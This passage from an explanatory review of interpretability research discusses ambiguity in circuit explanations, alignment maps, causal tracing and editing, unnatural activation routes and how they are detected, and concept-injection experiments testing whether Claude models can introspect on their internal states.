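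The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also did the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

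As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

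These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few chances to prove an explanation wrong. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a redundant network might run it in both. But redundancy is a less natural explanation when two different algorithms match perfectly. The ambiguity also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

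Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that we may not need a single explanation, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. This reply is reasonable if the goal is to control behaviour that researchers have already tested, but weaker if the goal is to anticipate behaviour on unusual inputs, where the explanations may make different predictions.

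### Can any network match any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that some map will then give perfect interchange accuracy between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
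2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough for its layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption means each layer preserves all the information in the input, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable in the algorithm. The third means the map can always select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the model never performs.

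Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions realistic. They show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

They also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using the indirect object identification task. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names in the sentence. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Those models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy over the course of the model's training roughly followed its performance on the task.

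Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical system implements any computation. They reply that an alignment can be real without explaining much. A contrived map that gives perfect control seems to be all anyone would need to understand one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But it is unlikely to help predict what the model will do on new inputs or after further training, which is nearly always what researchers want to know.

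This seems right, but it means that high interchange accuracy is no longer enough to show that a model uses an algorithm in the sense most readers would understand. The claim also depends on which maps the researcher allowed and on what the alignment predicts beyond the data used to find it.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

An earlier dispute was about whether researchers can confirm a mechanism by editing it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT models store facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored individual activations to see which brought back the right answer. The results suggested that the facts were stored in MLPs in the middle layers. Changing the weights of one of these MLPs made the model state a different fact, which seemed to confirm this.

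Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared edits at different layers and found that the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits could also work well in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. A successful edit at the traced location was therefore weak evidence that the tracing was right. They point out that such an edit doesn't show that editing there is necessary or the best option, or that stronger tracing results lead to better edits.

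*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) later addressed this question. Other researchers tested the edits themselves, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which an edited model reverted to the old fact when the question was paraphrased. In those cases, the edit had changed the answers to certain prompts more than it had changed the model's stored knowledge.

The finding by Hase and colleagues is consistent with causal tracing giving correct answers. Tracing measures where restoring an activation brings back a fact, while editing measures where new weights can override it. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a layer that played no part in retrieving a fact may still be able to override it with a different answer.

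### Saying exactly what a study measures

Joshi and colleagues propose that every interpretability study should specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the study's question. The class of interventions is the set of changes the researchers are considering. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. Applied to the dispute about facts, the proposal might give:

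| | Causal tracing | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | How much of the right answer's probability returns | How often the model gives the new answer |
| Interventions | Restoring one layer's activations after adding noise to the subject | Changing the weights of one layer's MLP |
| Explanations it cannot tell apart | The layer retrieves the fact, or passes on what earlier layers retrieved | The layer stored the old fact, or can merely override it |

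The two studies measure different things, so there was no strong reason to expect them to identify the same layer.

The members of an equivalence class depend on what researchers can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, no analysis of those reviews can separate sentiment from topic. Researchers would need to add negative film reviews, because more of the same data would leave the two confounded.

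How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual element within it. Researchers cannot list every explanation that fits the evidence for a large model, only those they have thought of. Even a partial list is useful, because a rival explanation suggests the next experiment, as the two separate numbers did in the addition example.

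In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed judging interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a practical task with varied enough conditions would rule out those explanations.

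### What makes a mechanism claim stronger?

The most direct way to rule out rival explanations is to test predictions on new inputs that differ from the old ones in a relevant way. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but interchange accuracy was low when the names had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure. Geiger and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which variables found with linear maps helped researchers predict a model's behavior on variants of a task. A model that judges whether a price falls within a range should use the same variable whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

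Restricting the alignment map also helps, for the same reason researchers often prefer linear probes. Linear maps are a natural choice because later parts of a network can easily use linearly encoded information. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. But small recurrent networks can encode a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, and a search limited to linear maps could miss such a mechanism.

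Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights is a useful check, much like a control task for a probe.

Agreement between methods is strongest as evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. Steering along a direction from distributed alignment search adds little evidence, because the search already selects directions for their effect on the output. Ablation is a better check. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a linear map that appeared to locate the carried 1 when Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers, but removing the map's two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair might partly explain why the drop was so small, but it is more likely that swapping values in those dimensions had worked by a route the model does not normally use.

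## Can an intervention succeed through a route the model never uses?

If an edit like the one to Llama's carried 1 creates an activation that the model would never compute by itself, later layers may produce the predicted output through a mechanism that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

A model's natural distribution is the range of activations it produces on ordinary inputs, without intervention. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an edited activation divergent if it falls outside this range. Divergence is harmless if it leaves the researcher's claim intact, and pernicious if it undermines that claim.

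### How edits leave the natural distribution

Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. If a researcher takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual numbers will eventually produce activations outside the natural set unless every combination of natural values is itself natural. That condition is unlikely to hold in a language model, because the numbers in an activation are correlated.

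Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods. In Llama 3 8B, they added concept vectors and replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In another Llama-based model, they used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap. All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than the natural baseline. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, since later layers may be unaffected by the difference.

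For example, suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. Adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of some number, changing it from 2 to 7 has no effect, even if 7 never occurs there naturally.

To show the pernicious case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that answers "A" if the sum of three hidden units is positive. They added the difference between the two classes' average activations to the activations for two class B inputs, and the network then answered "A" for both. For one input, the answer came from a unit that is also active on some natural class A inputs, while for the other it came entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Someone who checked only the answers would conclude that both interventions had succeeded through the same mechanism.

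An edit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In a larger version of this network, another input can push the answer towards a third class, C. When this input is 0.9, the edited network answers "C", although no natural activation would produce that answer with the input at 0.9. A researcher who tested only lower input values would have missed this side effect.

Whether an unnatural route matters depends on the claim. Stopping a model from refusing with a steering vector is enough to show that the vector can do this, whatever the route. But if the route is unnatural, the success is not evidence that the model uses this direction to determine whether to refuse. The same question applies to concept injection, because the experimenter creates an artificial state.

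### The dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way patching can mislead even when the patched values come from a real run. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, (a, b). The first, a, is 1 if a concept is present in the prompt and −1 if it is absent, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Changing b would affect the output, but b is 0 on every natural input. The component's natural activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and neither contributes to the output.

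Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

Let v be the diagonal, (1/√2, 1/√2), and patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The two dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1), so:

h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, so the output changes. The patch has turned a difference in a, which affects nothing, into a change in b, which affects the output. Patching a alone or replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), and patching b alone leaves (−1, 0). None of these three interventions changes the output. A researcher who patched only along the diagonal would not see this, and could wrongly conclude that this component normally passes the concept on.

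Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *a* "causally disconnected" and one like *b* "dormant". MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP expands the 768 numbers in the residual stream to 3,072, then compresses them back to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations therefore have no effect on its output, although they can vary with the prompt.

The researchers looked for the dormant-pathway effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to carry the order of the two names. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which played no significant role in the circuit found by Wang and colleagues, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the effects of patching between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

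| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

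A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching the residual-stream direction caused a fall well above 100%. Removing each direction's disconnected part left most of the residual-stream effect intact but eliminated most of the MLP effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that such directions should exist in any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will vary with the information passed between the components, and its output matrix can write back to the direction that carries this information. A successful patch there is therefore weak evidence that the MLP learned any role in the task.

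Hase and colleagues found that editing weights can change a fact even in layers where causal tracing shows little sign of it. The same effect may explain this result. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits in GPT-2 XL by editing activations along a single direction. In layers 20–35, the approximation worked about as well as the weight edits. Without the direction's disconnected part, it scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

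### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see the effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a poor test of whether the direction is genuine.

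Their counterexample is a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Patching h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. But the h₃ direction also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 doesn't change the output. Removing that part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives an output of only 1.8. The test removes 80% of the effect, which makes the genuine direction look like an illusion.

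The 80% depends on not rescaling the remaining direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. The same is true of the illusory direction, the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, so the test still cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is not enough by itself. The evidence against the MLP direction in GPT-2 also includes the failure of the whole-MLP patch and the success with random weights.

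Wu and colleagues also object to how the original study measured success. They interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own searches in the language model Alpaca had reached about 85%. They point out that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect, because lowering the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% already halves the difference. This is a fair warning, but GPT-2 small starts from an average logit difference of about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1, which is a large effect for one direction in one MLP.

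Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction could succeed just by making the model return the other answer, without capturing anything general about how the model recalls locations. The conference version of their paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the result on indirect objects, which held for new names and sentence templates.

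The two groups still disagree about whether the patched route counts as unused. In the two-coordinate example, b equals half of (a + b) minus half of (a − b). On natural inputs b is 0, so the two terms cancel. One could therefore say that the component always carries two active signals and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible for real models, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs.

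Patching experiments alone may not settle which description is better. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found that the MLPs carry hardly any information about the order of the names, while patching a direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers. The claim that the layer-8 MLP normally supplies this information would be wrong under either description. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through it.

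### Planting hidden routes

Methods for detecting unnatural routes are hard to test, because in an ordinary model nobody knows which interventions have used one. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting routes themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations across GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The models had two tasks. One was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each configuration had 24 planted units, and each unit computed:

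activation = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the input to an MLP after the edited layer, and u is a chosen direction. The researchers set b higher than u · x ever gets on the benchmark prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. But an edit that pushes x far enough along u will activate the unit.

Some planted units affected the answer directly. Others pushed either one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version, the units pushed 128 existing neurons, but Liu and Chen limited each neuron to values it has on natural prompts, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

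For each successful intervention, the researchers switched off the planted units and checked whether the model still gave the predicted answer. If it did not, the success had depended on a planted route. They could then score detection methods by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

Liu and Chen found that the distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural one was nearly useless as a warning sign. On the pronoun task, its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so edits that succeeded through planted routes tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded properly. They suggest that the planted routes let small edits change the model's decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones. If so, the scores partly reflect how strong the researchers made the routes, and a naturally occurring route might be easier or harder to detect this way.

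### Testing downstream of the edit

Liu and Chen's own method looks at what happens after the edit. They recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeated the edited run while clamping each neuron, which means forcing it to stay within its range. If the decision depended on unnatural activity, clamping should weaken it:

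score = (logit difference − logit difference after clamping) / typical natural logit difference

The logit difference is positive when it favours the answer the edited model gave, and negative scores are set to 0. Suppose an edit produces a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical difference on natural prompts is 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so clamping removed as much support for the edited model's answer as an answer typically has on natural prompts.

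A variant first replaces each later MLP activation with the closest point in a space fitted to 30 similar natural activations, then clamps the neurons. This can also remove unnatural combinations. The table gives the range of average AUROC scores across models and tasks.

| Planted route | Distance at the edit | Clamping | Matching, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their natural range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
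| Only the combination is unnatural | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first row partly result from the design. For units that affect the answer directly, clamping switches the unit off, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the interventions. They treat these cases as a sanity check.

The second row is more informative about routes that nobody planted, and its results are mixed. The variant scored 0.73–0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Some scores also changed by as much as 0.21 when Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware.

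### Learned searches find the planted routes

Distributed alignment search does not favour the route that the model normally uses, so it can also find a planted one. Liu and Chen ran the search on models with planted routes that take some neurons out of their natural range. On the pronoun task, planted routes supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81–100% of the successes, depending on the model and the kind of route.

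Results on the verb task varied more. The share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 and 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low GPT-2 share to a strong natural signal.

The strength of an intervention matters too. The researchers also learned directions on the unmodified models, then added the planted routes and applied the directions at 0.2 to 4 times the usual strength. On the pronoun task, 31–77% of the successful interventions depended mainly on a planted route, even though the directions were learned before those routes existed.

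In a further test, Liu and Chen tried to exclude the genuine signal by barring the search from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions along which activations varied most. The restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, and planted routes dominated 76–100% of those successes. An intervention can therefore have high interchange accuracy without providing any evidence about the natural mechanism.

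The researchers could partly prevent this by penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on planted routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on planted routes. The penalty seems to help only when the search can reach the genuine signal.

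### How common is this in unmodified models?

The planted routes show that an intervention can succeed through a route the model never uses, but not how often this happens, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They also added the indirect object task for all but the smaller Pythia model. They counted successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For full patches, concept vectors and ordinary distributed alignment search, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

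The restricted search also showed little sign of a hidden route. In the larger Pythia model, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples when the researchers excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one the ordinary search had found. None of the restricted search's 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so success outside them does not by itself indicate a hidden route.

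Qwen was the exception. When the restricted search excluded one or four of the directions of greatest variation, 30–32% of its successes on the verb task scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). On the pronoun task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from edits at the final token and involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because Qwen has no planted route that they could switch off to confirm the diagnosis. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which makes the score less reliable.

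A score above 1 is a demanding threshold, so Liu and Chen checked how often planted routes would exceed it. This threshold detected 80–94% of the successes that depended on routes with neurons outside their natural range, but at most 2.6% of those that depended only on unnatural combinations. The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence, on these tasks, against the first kind of route, but almost no evidence against the second.

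The test can also miss routes through attention heads or other token positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP. The researchers estimated the natural ranges from the same sentence templates that they used for the interventions, so a wider sample of text might change what counts as unnatural.

### Off-target effects in the brain

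Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they silence or stimulate part of a brain. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary manipulations with permanent lesions of the same areas in rats and songbirds. *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, in The Scientist, reported that the effects could be very different. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird case in which temporarily silencing a forebrain area disrupted behaviour by disturbing activity in another area downstream. The behaviour recovered once the downstream area adjusted, so the initial disruption was poor evidence that the behaviour needed the silenced area.

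*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reviews the closest parallel to a dormant pathway, an experiment by Trouche and colleagues. They silenced neurons in the hippocampus that had been active while an animal was in a place it associated with cocaine. Previously quiet neurons there then became active, and the animal lost its preference for the place. An observer who knew only which cells the researchers had silenced could have attributed the whole effect to their loss.

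Language models are simpler in that their weights stay fixed during an experiment, so they cannot recover over several days as an animal can.

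## How does injecting a concept test whether a model knows its own state?

Concept injection means steering a model with a known concept vector while asking it about its own internal state. Researchers use it because conversation alone can't show whether a model's self-reports are introspective. If a model writes that it is thinking about the ocean, the transcript doesn't show what its internal state was, so the report could be accurate or a confabulation, a plausible account that isn't based on that state.

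When experimenters inject a concept into a model's activations, they know which concept is there, and the prompt contains no clue to it. This removes the shortcut in the task by Ji-An and colleagues, where a classifier could predict the right answers from the text. Experimenters can also leave the concept out, or inject a different one, and see whether the model's report changes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced this test using Anthropic's Claude models. The paper first appeared online in 2025, so even the newest model it covers, Claude Opus 4.1, is no longer recent.

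### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude says that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state it describes | A model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
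| Internality | The state's influence does not run through text the model has already written | A steered model writes several sentences about the sea, then infers from them that it is preoccupied with the sea |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while reporting it | A model steered towards "love" starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and ends it with "love" |

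The "love" report could meet the other three criteria. But the model might have begun its answer with "I am thinking about" regardless of its state, and the steering might have affected only the last word. In that case, the model did not represent the fact that it was thinking about love until it had finished the sentence.

Lindsey tests for metacognitive representation only indirectly, and the main experiment does so by asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. Steering towards "dust" makes the word "dust" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely. Lindsey therefore treats a correct "yes" as evidence that the model has registered something about its state, perhaps only that the state is unusual in the context.

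### The main experiment

To make a concept vector, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the model's answer. Lindsey then subtracted the average of the same measurement for 100 other words:

v(dust) = h(dust) − average of h over the other words

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as the request for information. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words this way, including "oceans", "poetry" and "algorithms".

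The test prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey added αv to the residual stream at the layer the vector came from, starting just before the words "Trial 1" and continuing until the end of the response. The strength α was 1, 2, 4 or 8, and each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials.

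Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the responses. To pass, a response had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and only then name the right concept or a close relative. The internality criterion requires this order because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text. One response from Opus 4.1 failed because it named the concept too early. It denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

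The grader's instructions were slightly looser than this rule. They let the grader accept a detection that came "along with" the concept, and one example of an acceptable answer was a model saying that it felt drawn to the idea of the word. As with the "love" report, the concept might have affected only the end of that answer. But the model still had to depart from its usual denial to begin such a sentence, so the looseness probably matters less than it seems.

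### How often did the models succeed?

Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model, with an injection strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. None of the production models (the versions Anthropic released) claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials with no injection.

With 50 trials, 20% is about 10 successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best layer and strength from many also tends to inflate the result. But the difference from the control trials is much too large to be luck. A model that guessed would have reported injections as often in control trials as in real ones, and would rarely have named the right word.

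Claude Opus 4 also did well. The other seven production models did worse, and their scores didn't closely follow their general capability. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, whose training was meant to minimise refusals. Some of these often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. Others, including the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 3, succeeded significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, so a low score may partly reflect how Anthropic trained a model to talk about itself.

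Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, showed no net success. Lindsey calculated this as:

net success = rate of correct identifications − rate of false alarms

This measure is strict because any claim to detect a thought in a control trial counts as a false alarm, while an injection trial counts as a success only if the model names the right concept. Suppose a model names the right concept in 10% of injection trials and claims to detect a thought in 15% of control trials. Its net success is −5 percentage points, although it is very unlikely to have named that many concepts by guessing. The base models' scores are good evidence that their claims of detection are unreliable, but not that the injections had no effect on what they reported.

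Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people.

### How the models failed

Even at the best setting, Opus 4.1 failed on about four trials in five. At low strengths, it usually denied detecting anything. Those denials may only reflect weak injections, but Opus 4.1 also missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for it to detect others.

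Sometimes the injected concept affected the model's denial that it had detected one. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had influenced the output, but the self-report was wrong. Successful steering is therefore not, by itself, evidence of introspection.

When the injection was strong, the concept dominated the response. Injected with "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and injected with "poetry", it talked about poetry instead of answering the question. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. An injection therefore has to be strong enough for the model to report it but weak enough that the model can still answer.

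### Ruling out simpler explanations

An injection might make a model say "yes" more often whatever the question, perhaps by lowering its confidence. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

This rules out a push towards "yes" that is strong enough to overturn any "no". A weaker push might still change the answer to a question about injected thoughts, if the model is less certain about that than about breathing underwater. Lindsey also found that when the prompt didn't mention injection and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 responses suggested any awareness of the concept. Most of the increase could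 come from the model detecting the injection without identifying the concept, or from a bias towards "yes" on this kind of question.

The vector may also make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought about dust gives it a way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention dust without claiming to detect anything. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, so the original result doesn't seem to be explained by the model needing a way to mention the concept.

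Lindsey also injected random vectors to test whether any large disturbance would be detected. Opus 4.1 reported these only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials. The size of the disturbance therefore can't fully explain the detections at strength 2. But at strength 4, the model detected a subtracted concept vector about as often as an added one, even though the reversed vector has no obvious meaning.

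The model named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania" for both random and reversed vectors, in no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these answers up, but adds that the detections may still be genuine. If so, a model can detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than detecting it. Once a model has said that it detects a thought, steering towards "dust" makes "dust" a likely next word anyway. Lindsey agrees that the detection is the part that needs explaining.

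### Three other experiments

Lindsey ran three further experiments, which differ in what they change and what they measure.

| Experiment | What Lindsey changed | What Lindsey measured |
|---|---|---|
| Injected thoughts (the main experiment) | Activations | Whether the model reports the concept |
| Thoughts and text | Activations on the tokens of a sentence | Which word the model names, and whether it can copy the sentence |
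| Prefilled words | The model's previous answer, and activations before it | Whether the model disowns the answer |
| Control on request | The instructions in the prompt | Activations |

Lindsey made the vector for "bread" from a prompt containing that word, so injecting it might cause the model to process its input as though it had read "bread". To test this, Lindsey injected concepts over the tokens of unrelated sentences. In separate runs, the prompt asked the model to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about while reading it. The repetition had to be exact. For the word the model reported thinking about, a grader chose the closest match from ten words, so chance was 10%.

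All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. But an impulse to say "bread" would be enough to name the right word, so this is weaker evidence of metacognitive representation than the main experiment. The result may also be fragile, since Lindsey found that the Opus models did much worse without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

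Users of Claude can write the beginning of its answer, which is known as prefilling. Lindsey asked the models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and models usually said that it was an accident.

A model that says it didn't mean to write "bread" might have reread the sentence and judged the word an unlikely response, or it might have checked what its earlier activations had predicted it would say. In the second case, injecting the concept "bread" into those activations should make the model accept the word as its own. Lindsey found this effect in many models, most strongly in Opus 4 and 4.1. Opus 4.1 sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of the word.

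This experiment had good controls. In Opus 4.1, injecting a random concept instead of the one that matched the prefilled word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the matching concept after the prefilled answer. The most effective layer was slightly past the middle of the model, and the layer that worked best in the main experiment had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the two results probably come from different mechanisms.

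The answer to "did you mean to say that?" therefore depends causally on activations from before the prefilled word. Those activations might represent an intention to say "bread", or the injection might have made the sentence seem related to bread, making "bread" a reasonable response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but this shows only that the injection had not overwritten the words. Lindsey describes rereading and introspecting as two ends of a spectrum, because a model can draw on any stage of its earlier processing.

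Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states when asked. Lindsey told the models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the sentence and the word's concept vector. The models wrote the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in similarity had to come from the instructions.

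On average, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words even when told not to think about it. Promising a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. Phrases such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none. By the final layer, the representation had faded to the ordinary level in Opus 4.1 but was still present in the Claude 3 models.

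Lindsey intervened on the instructions but only observed the activations, so the experiment can't show whether the representation has any effect. Lindsey also says this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

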